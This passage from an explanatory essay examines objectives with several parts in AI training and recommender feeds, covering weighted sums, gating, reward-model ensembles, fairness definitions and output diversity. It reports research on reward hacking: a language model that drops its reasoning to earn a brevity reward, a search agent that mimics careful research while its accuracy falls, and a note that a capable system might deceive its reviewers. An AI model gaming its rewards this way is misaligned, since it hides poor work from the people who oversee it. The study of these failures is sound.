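| Strict priority | Rank by reliability, and use appeal only to break ties. | A, B, C |
| Gating | Start with reliability, and add appeal only if reliability is at least 5. The totals are 12, 11 and 3. | A, B, C |
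| Undominated set | Drop an article if another is better on one score and no worse on the other. An editor chooses from the rest. | All three remain |

Averaging A's and C's scores gives 6 for reliability and 6.5 for appeal, which matches B on one score and beats it on the other. Any weighted sum therefore ranks either A or C above B, even though B may be the compromise the editors want.

Strict priority ignores appeal unless two articles tie on reliability, which rarely happens when scores have several decimal places. Gating gives appeal more influence. If B's appeal rose to 7, its gated total would be 13 and it would overtake A, while strict priority would still put A first. A constraint treats reliabilities of 4.9 and 5.0 very differently, and gives writers no reason to aim higher than 5. Designers also use constraints to require fair treatment of groups.

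Letting a person choose among the undominated options avoids fixing a rule for combining the objectives in advance. No editor could do this for every post in a feed, but people could choose among a few versions of a ranking algorithm, each making a different trade-off.

### Is one number enough?

Most reinforcement learning combines all objectives into one number, the reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising such a reward could produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and set up a company. They accepted that people have several aims, but held that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

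Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent systems need several separate rewards. Animals, for example, have distinct drives such as hunger and pain, and must respond to pain much sooner. Evolution produced these drives by selecting for reproduction alone, so a system trained on one reward might develop several internal ones. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility but think it more practical to design the separate rewards directly. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources.

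Premise 4 depends on what designers lose by merging several aims. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can never select some compromises, such as article B. The fault lies in adding the scores, not in using one number, because a different single number can select B. Rating each article by the lower of its two scores gives 3, 5 and 3, so B wins.

No single number can represent strict priority when scores can take any value on a continuous scale, but this matters little in practice. If scores are whole numbers up to ten, multiplying reliability by 100 and adding appeal ranks the articles by reliability first and uses appeal only to break ties.

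The loss is more serious when a system makes many choices. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports proofs that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single objective. Suppose a newspaper wants half of its lead stories to be local, and trains a system to choose them using a fixed reward for each kind of story. The system will always lead with a local story if those earn more, and never if they earn less. If the rewards are equal, nothing in them favours an even split. The newspaper needs a separate constraint on the share of local stories.

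Merging scores also discards information that people need later. A system that has learned only from totals cannot easily adjust when its owners change their priorities, and its owners cannot tell which aim it gave up for which. Vamplew and colleagues propose training a system to find the best behaviour for each of many possible trade-offs, then letting people select one and review the results. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that scores animal safety, human safety, damage and output separately could detect that it has never had to trade these off, and ask a person what to do or shut down.

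Their paper offers an argument but no experiment, and they concede that a very capable system might deceive the people reviewing it. Keeping the scores separate also only postpones the choice between them. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act before anyone can tell it what to do.

### Several measures of one goal

Designers sometimes combine several measures of the same value because each one is unreliable. For example, they can train a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores. An ensemble helps if its models make different mistakes, because when one model scores an answer too highly, the others probably will not.

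The benefit depends on how similar the mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If *J* judges make errors of the same typical size, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

judges. Four judges with unrelated errors are worth four. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth only 1.6, and even a hundred such judges are worth just under two.

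This limits how hard developers can optimise. Suppose a system writes *K* answers and keeps the one the panel scores highest. If the errors are light-tailed, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel will overrate this answer by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* is an upper bound on the variance of the panel's average error. This limit is the same for a single judge with 32 answers, a panel worth 1.6 judges with 256, and a panel worth four with about a million. A panel with independent errors therefore protects against a much stronger search than one with correlated errors.

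Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real judge models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the judges' errors against another model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by all four judges.

Comparing the judges' scores with each other also can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Someone therefore has to check the scores against evidence from outside the panel.

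Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average score of five judges picked out a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Panels of five beat single judges by only 2.8 percentage points, but the panels overrated their chosen answers much less. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did no better than a plain average.

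Training against an ensemble gives similarly mixed results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the reward models had differed since their first round of training. But some kinds of hacking persisted because every model in the ensemble made the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. The language model improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as also happened with a single judge.

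### Rubrics, checklists and combined rewards

Adding measures of different values tests premise 4 more directly, and developers of language models now do this routinely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often combine a reward for correct answers with others for format, length or style. When training a model to write programs, they may reward it both for passing tests and for writing fast code.

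Open-ended tasks such as giving advice have no single correct answer, so developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer on each criterion. A checklist is a simple rubric whose items are yes-or-no questions. Rubrics are more specific than the general written principles that some developers use in training. For a question about a medicine, for example, the criteria might be that the answer gives the dose, explains the side effects and warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug.

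Developers then have to turn these scores into a reward. Many use a weighted sum, while others use constraints or first rescale each score so that none dominates. A weighted sum has a weakness here, because an answer that meets five easy criteria but omits the warning about the interaction could still score five out of six.

### When a second reward makes a model worse

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the simple version of premise 4. They show that adding a reward for something people want can make a model much worse at its main task. Their explanation starts with a small model of training in which an answer can earn a main reward for being correct and a second for being short.

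The system can make a short guess (the easy behaviour), try to solve the problem (the useful behaviour), or do neither and earn nothing. Two numbers describe the task. *Compatibility* is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, which is 0.1 for either behaviour. The *primary success rate* is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem earns the main reward if it does not earn both, which is 0.9.

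A guess is therefore always short and is correct 10% of the time. An attempt to solve the problem is both short and correct 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time it is too long, but 90% of those long answers are still correct, so its total chance of being correct is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91.

| Behaviour | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Equal sum | Assumed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
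| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Useful | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The true value in the last column assumes that correctness matters nine times as much as brevity. By that measure, problem-solving is more than four times as good as guessing. Guessing still scores higher on the equal sum, because it earns its reward every time while problem-solving sometimes fails. For someone who cared equally about correctness and brevity, guessing would be the right choice.

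Li and colleagues studied training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the language model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. They proved that, in their small model, average GRPO updates lead to the easy behaviour from any starting point. The result covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is earned, as long as compatibility and the success rate are both below 1. In a simulation that began with nine times as many attempts at solving as guesses, the useful behaviour became more common at first, but guessing later took over.

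They then trained real language models on hard mathematics problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. *Pass@4* is the share of new problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
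|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the equal sum, the model stopped working through problems and wrote only a final answer. When asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21, a smaller model trained the same way answered 1 (the correct answer is 4) without showing any working.

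The gated reward gave nothing for a wrong answer, half a point for a correct but long one, and a full point for a correct and short one. In the small model of training, this scores the easy behaviour 0.10 and the useful one about 0.51. With this reward, Qwen3-4B wrote answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and solved nearly as many problems. For someone who cared only about solving problems, though, training on correctness alone was still best.

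### Why changing the weights did not help

Giving brevity a weight of 0.1 did not fix the problem, even though the weighted sum then equals the assumed true value. It failed because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight answers in a group are wrong, and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers earn 0.1 and the long ones earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the rescaled rewards are +1 for short answers and −1 for long ones. With a weight of 0.5, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, and the rescaled rewards are the same. The weight cancels out, so on every such problem a small weight pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a large one.

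The weighted sum worked in one of the four mathematics settings that Li and colleagues tried. In that setting, the second reward was for giving negative answers, a deliberately useless goal that imitated a flaw in an automatic grader. The weighted sum worked for Qwen3-4B, but a smaller model ended up giving negative answers nearly every time at every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed this.

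The weights would matter in a training method that skips the division. Li and colleagues tested such a method with equal weights, and it failed too. In their small model, unequal weights would make this method favour the useful behaviour only if the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight was below the primary success rate. Weights of 0.1 for brevity and 0.9 for correctness would still favour guessing on any problem where the success rate was below about 11%.

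Other rules for combining the brevity reward with correctness also failed. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short gave a pass@4 of 0.219, because a long correct solution earned nothing while a lucky guess earned full marks. A constraint requiring enough short answers did no better. The comparison did not include a minimum level of correctness, which would be the more natural constraint. Randomly leaving out the brevity reward half the time, a technique designed for rubrics, preserved only 40% of the accuracy that Qwen3-4B reached when trained on correctness alone. A light penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the collapse, and a heavy one stopped the model from learning.

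The problem also appeared outside mathematics. When Qwen3-4B learned to write programs, adding a speed reward in an equally weighted sum cut its pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. Gating instead kept pass@4 at 0.595, and the programs ran about 11% faster than those from training on correctness alone.

These experiments used simple second rewards with sharp cut-offs, which may have encouraged shortcuts more than usual. A reward that declined gradually with length might have done less damage. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. Still, the result shows that adding a reasonable value is not always safe.

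Gating also requires choosing a main reward. Li and colleagues trained a model briefly on each reward alone and chose the one that changed its behaviour least, reasoning that shortcuts look very unlike the model's ordinary answers. This method picked out correctness every time. But it detects how easily a model can exploit a reward, not how much people care about it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle several main goals.

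### A five-part reward for a search agent

Verma (2026), in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in an objective with more parts. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent gained points for an answer that overlapped with the correct one and for basing it on the pages it had found. It lost points for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed commands.

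Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers to new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look like a careful researcher because that was easier than answering correctly. By step 1,302 its answers had become long and degenerate. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

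To fix this, Verma multiplied the other four parts by a number that rises smoothly with correctness, from 0 for a completely wrong answer to about 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one. The agent therefore still gains something from improving a partly correct answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking then stopped.

In later comparisons, an agent trained on the plain sum performed worse than one with the gate but did not collapse, perhaps because these runs included a technique for stabilising training. An agent rewarded only for correctness did collapse, after about 600 steps, and made far too many searches. So the extra parts were useful, even though their plain sum had failed earlier. Verma suggests that combining different rewards keeps an agent learning because they rarely all stop giving useful feedback at once. These are one practitioner's experiments with a small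 agent, so they are better evidence of how training can fail than of how often it does.

When an answer is completely wrong, the gate also removes the penalties, so the agent isn't penalised for wasted searches. That may be acceptable for penalties on inefficiency, but it would be dangerous for penalties on harm. A penalty for telling a patient to take a fatal dose should apply whether or not the rest of the answer is correct.

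### Choosing weights for a feed

Weighted sums remain common in feeds, partly because staff can understand and adjust them. A leaked TikTok formula took the predicted chances that a user would play, like or comment on a video and the predicted watch time, multiplied each by a weight, and added the results. Companies usually set such weights by hand, using experiments, surveys and judgement. The choice of weights can have large effects. Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence linked the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity.

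In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) worked out how a platform should weight signals such as clicks and likes. They call a signal *value-faithful* if people are more likely to give it to things they value on reflection. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on many things that turn out to be worthless. But the platform also has to predict each signal, and it predicts rare ones less accurately. If nobody games the system, the best weight for a signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction error.

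Giving the most weight to the most meaningful signal can be a mistake. For example, suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and an error variance of 0.1, while clicks have 0.1 and 0.02. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 3 for likes and 5 for clicks, so clicks should get more weight even though we learn less from each click about what people value.

Milli and colleagues then added two content producers who compete for the top position and can put effort into inflating each signal. In this model both make the same effort, so users see the same ranking as before and only the producers are worse off. But the model assumes that gaming a signal does not change how valuable the content is. It would therefore leave out the kind of harm Facebook's researchers found, where a political party wrote angrier posts to suit the ranking.

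They also applied their method to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights they calculated gave users more value than weights that ignored prediction error. These weights also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality websites, although the method targeted neither. A designer can therefore sometimes serve a societal value by choosing better weights for existing signals, without adding a new term. However, the analysis used links people had already shared and did not test the weights on live feeds, where publishers would have adapted to them.

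### The case for simple objectives

Some practitioners prefer fewer terms. *Simple Objectives Work Better* (Delgado, Lind and colleagues, 2019) describes how Groupon, an online marketplace for discounted deals, ranked its offers. Its formula was a weighted sum of the chance that a customer would buy a deal, the expected sale price and the expected value to the company. An extra adjustment stopped expensive deals from dominating. The formula gave staff many ways to change the ranking, but nobody could state clearly what trade-off it made.

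The team replaced it with a simpler objective. For existing customers, the system ranked deals by expected financial value, which is the chance of a purchase multiplied by its value to Groupon. For new visitors, the only goal was a sign-up or a purchase. In an experiment that split customer visits evenly between the old and new formulas, the new one raised the rate of purchases by 1.56% and financial value by 1.43%.

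Delgado and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better financial estimates, which they introduced at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much simplicity contributed. The old formula was also only weakly multifaceted. All three of its parts depended on the chance of a purchase, and two were amounts of money. A single expected amount of money could therefore replace them with little loss, whereas accuracy and fairness have no such common unit.

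They also advise including only outcomes that a company can define clearly and predict accurately. This makes an objective more reliable, but it excludes many of the values that premise 4 is meant to protect, since those are often the hardest to measure. Groupon's ranking system still had a separate step for diversity and fairness after the scoring, and the experiment replaced only the scoring formula.

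### What more terms need in order to work

The Groupon example and Li and colleagues' mathematics example both suggest testing a new term by asking how a system could most easily raise it and what people would lose if it did. A reward for brevity failed this test because a model could earn it by giving up on the problem. Freshness at the Dutch financial newspaper passed because readers of financial news already clicked on recent articles.

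A multifaceted objective therefore needs an aggregation rule that stops the system from scoring well by satisfying only the easy parts. Gating does this when one part clearly comes first and the system can at least sometimes achieve it. If the system never achieves that part, the gate removes all the other rewards too, and the system has nothing to learn from. Values that people want to protect whatever else happens, such as safety, are better suited to a constraint or a penalty that always applies.

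Developers also need to watch each part separately during training. In Verma's search agent, the total reward looked good, and only a separate test of accuracy revealed the problem. If several judges measure a part, developers also need outside checks on it, because the judges may all make the same error.

None of these rules determines which value should come first. Correctness is an easy choice for a mathematics problem, but a newspaper's readers may disagree about whether a feed should put reliability, local news or a wider range of opinions ahead of their own interests. Li and colleagues' method, which selects the reward that changes a model least, would still choose one, but without regard to what the readers wanted.

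## Fairness and diversity as parts of an objective

People who want AI systems to pursue societal values often begin with fairness and diversity. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a list of values compiled from earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. But a system can only optimise what it can measure, and "fairness" and "diversity" each cover several measurable things, some of which conflict.

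### A health algorithm with the wrong target

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients likely to need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large hospital.

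The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of the group put forward. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in health closed, their share rose to 46.5%.

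The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care over the coming year as a proxy for their needs. Sicker patients cost more on average, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

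Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
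| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The case supports premise 4, since adding the missing value to the objective removed most of the measured harm.

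Adding a fairness term to the old target would probably have done less than changing the target. One common term requires the algorithm to select the same share of each group. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those put forward, so this rule would have given them fewer places. Another requires scores to be equally accurate for each group. The scores nearly met that standard for cost, since in the top 5% Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A fairness term about health could have helped, but it would have needed health data, which the developers could have used as the target instead. Obermeyer and colleagues did not train an algorithm with a fairness term, so this comparison is based on what the terms require, not on measured results.

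The new target is still a proxy. Medical records make patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, as in the project to predict strokes.

### Three definitions of fairness

Changing the target worked because hardly anyone disputes that the sickest patients should come first. People disagree more about how an algorithm's mistakes should fall on different groups. Suppose an algorithm flags defendants who it predicts will commit another crime. Most statistical definitions of fairness compare groups in one of three ways:

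- *Demographic parity* requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group.
- *Equalised error rates* require it to make mistakes equally often in each group. It must wrongly flag the same share of the people who will not reoffend (the *false-positive rate*) and overlook the same share of those who will (the *miss rate*).
- *Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If 70% of the people with a certain score reoffend in one group, 70% must do so in the other. For a simple flag, the matching requirement is equal *precision*, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

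The second and third definitions came into conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally precise for both must have unequal error rates, such as those ProPublica found.

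### Why the definitions conflict

Take a group of *N* people with a *base rate* of *p*, meaning that a share *p* of them will reoffend. If the miss rate is *m*, the algorithm correctly flags *Np*(1 − *m*) people. If its precision is *v*, it makes (1 − *v*)/*v* false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend gives

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

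If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates can match only if their base rates do. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
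| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The groups' overall flag rates also differ, so demographic parity fails too. Equalising the false-positive rates would lower either precision in group B or recall in group A. Raising group B's rate to 20% would wrongly flag 160 people and cut precision there to 50%. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping its precision would catch only 100 of its 500 reoffenders.

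In Chouldechova's COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, any algorithm with equal precision and equal miss rates for the two groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let *p* be the group's base rate, *x* the average score of the people who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). Two groups with different base rates can therefore share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect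 prediction. They also proved that scores can come close to being calibrated and having equal *x* and *y* across groups only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judges.

A designer therefore can't add fairness to an objective without choosing a definition. Penalising violations of all three would produce a compromise that usually satisfies none of them exactly.

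### Which definition suits which decision

The choice depends partly on what happens to the people the algorithm flags. Flores and colleagues, who criticised ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test. Chouldechova replied that a calibrated tool can still do unequal harm when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B. When a tool steers people towards support, as the health algorithm did, failing to flag someone who needs it matters more, because that person goes without help.

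Chouldechova found demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime. It suits hiring and university admissions better, since law or policy may call for similar acceptance rates across groups. American employment regulators use a looser version, which Kusner and Loftus describe in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020). Each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, so if 25% of women receive job offers, at least 20% of men should too.

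Kusner and Loftus also point out that treating people with the same outcome equally overlooks unfairness in the outcome itself. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled borrowers will be able to repay a loan. A lender can approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group and still pass that discrimination on. Records of reoffending are similarly flawed because they usually show who the police arrested again, not who committed another crime. Calibration and equalised error rates are both calculated as if such records were accurate, so neither would correct a badly chosen target like the health algorithm's.

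### Fair to groups but not to subgroups

A fairness measure can also miss unfairness within the groups it compares. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagined a population split evenly by race and gender, and an algorithm that accepts only Black men and White women. The algorithm accepts half of each racial group and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both race and gender, even though it rejects every Black woman and every White man.

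Designers can check subgroups too, but the number of subgroups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. Designers also cannot require fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect algorithm is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues required fairness only for subgroups that a simple rule can define, but proved that finding the worst-treated of these is still computationally hard in the worst case.

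In practice, approximate methods can often find the subgroup that a model treats worst. Kearns and colleagues pit two programs against each other. A learner searches for accurate predictions, and an auditor searches for the subgroup those predictions treat worst, which the learner must then take into account. After many rounds, the auditor has little left to find. This is a better use of optimisation than a fixed fairness measure because the system searches for the measure's gaps as well as for high scores.

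Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, compared this method on four datasets with one that enforced fairness only for broad groups. On three of them, the broad-group method left much more unfairness among subgroups. Even so, tightening the requirement for broad groups also reduced unfairness among their subgroups on all but one dataset, so a partial measure of fairness was usually better than none, as premise 4 predicts.

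Reducing unfairness lowered accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Kearns and colleagues measured unfairness by multiplying a subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its false-positive rate and the overall rate. When predicting which American communities had high rates of violent crime, they cut the worst value from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup of 10% of the population, that means shrinking a 26-point gap to less than 5 points. The share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 16%. On data about students' grades, removing all the unfairness the auditor could detect added only 2 percentage points of error. These datasets had at most about 2,000 entries, and the researchers tested the algorithms on their training data, so results for new people would probably be somewhat worse.

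### Diversity of items, viewpoints and outputs

Diversity is even less of a single concept than fairness. A news feed has diverse *items* if it covers many topics or sources, and diverse *viewpoints* if it carries different opinions on the same issue. Ten articles on ten topics from one party's newspaper would be diverse in topic but not in viewpoint. A language model has diverse *outputs* if it gives different answers when many people ask it the same question.

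It also matters whether a designer measures diversity within each reader's recommendations or across all readers. At the Dutch financial newspaper, each reader's recommendations covered few of the day's articles, but all the readers' lists together covered most of them. People in a society can each read narrowly but cover a wide range together, or they can all read the same broad selection.

Sanne Vrijenhoek and other researchers proposed a measure of news diversity called RADio in 2022. It compares the mix of articles in a recommended list with a reference mix, such as everything published that day, and gives more weight to articles near the top because readers are more likely to see them. It measures the difference between the two mixes using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

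For example, suppose half of the day's articles about a new tax support it and half oppose it. A list of four articles has two supporting ones followed by two opposing ones. If every article counts equally, the list matches the reference and the divergence is 0. If the articles are instead weighted by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the supporting ones account for 72% of the weight and the divergence is about 0.04. If all four articles support the tax, the divergence rises to about 0.31.

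The score is useful only if the reference is well chosen. If the reference is the day's articles and 90% of them support the tax, a list that gives supporting articles 90% of the weight gets a perfect score. A designer could instead use an even split or the split in an opinion poll, and each would produce a different feed. Someone also has to label each article's viewpoint. An optimiser could then satisfy the measure with the weakest opposing articles, much as an algorithm can satisfy a fairness measure at the expense of subgroups. A feed with a wide range of viewpoints can also be uncivil, and some researchers rank posts by political hostility instead.

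### Why language models give similar answers

Developers usually reward a language model for one answer at a time. Diversity is a property of a set of answers, so this reward cannot measure a loss of variety, and training pushes the model towards repeating whichever answer scores best.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model slows this narrowing but does not stop it. With a penalty of weight *β*, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. A standard reward model would score the first answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the second. With *β* at 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With *β* at 0.1, which allows harder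 optimisation, it gives that answer 98% of the time.

According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human preferences made outputs less diverse than those of the original model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced where this loss occurs in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions of the model from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each question across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the original model's diversity.

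| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training substantially reduced the diversity of the Instruct version's answers but had very little effect on the Think version, which had already lost most of its diversity by imitating answers from just two other models. The choice of training examples therefore mattered at least as much as the reward. The Think version lost 78% of its diversity on a set of questions about contested values, where a range of answers matters most.

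Some of the loss was harmless, since a model also becomes less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost about 63% of their diversity, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The version trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons.

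The result also depends on the measure of diversity. The Think version's stories used far more varied wording than the original model's, but their meanings were more alike. A developer who rewarded varied wording would have concluded that training had made the model more diverse.

### Do different models think alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also converge, which would limit the diversity gained by using several. They put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, repeating each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

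*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these numbers lack a good comparison. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar. Pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but the effect is smaller than it first appeared.

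Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the same comparison may accurately reflect human habits. Such repetition would still be a loss if people relied on models for fresh ideas, but it would not show that training had narrowed the range of answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that better prompts increase variety. When they told models to write as poets known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when a model is used cannot restore diversity on their own, but they tested switching off the model's written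 reasoning, not rewording the prompt.

### Rewarding variety directly

The more direct remedy is to score a group of answers together and include their variety in the reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a method that measures variety with a determinant, a number calculated from the similarities between all the answers in the group. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which gives 0 for identical answers, 0.36 for a similarity of 0.8 and 1 for unrelated answers. If any two answers in a larger group are identical, the whole group scores 0. In tests on stories, summaries, instructions and reasoning, the method made answers considerably more diverse without lowering their quality score.

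Researchers at Meta and two American universities went further with a method called Darling, which trains a separate model to judge whether answers differ in meaning and not just in wording. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), they report that models trained with Darling produced better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone on five tests of writing and following instructions. The Darling models also solved more competition mathematics problems, on the first attempt and over several attempts. The researchers attribute this to the reward for variety, which they say made the models explore more approaches during training, some of which were better. If so, the trade-off between variety and quality was smaller here than the Olmo 3 stories suggest.

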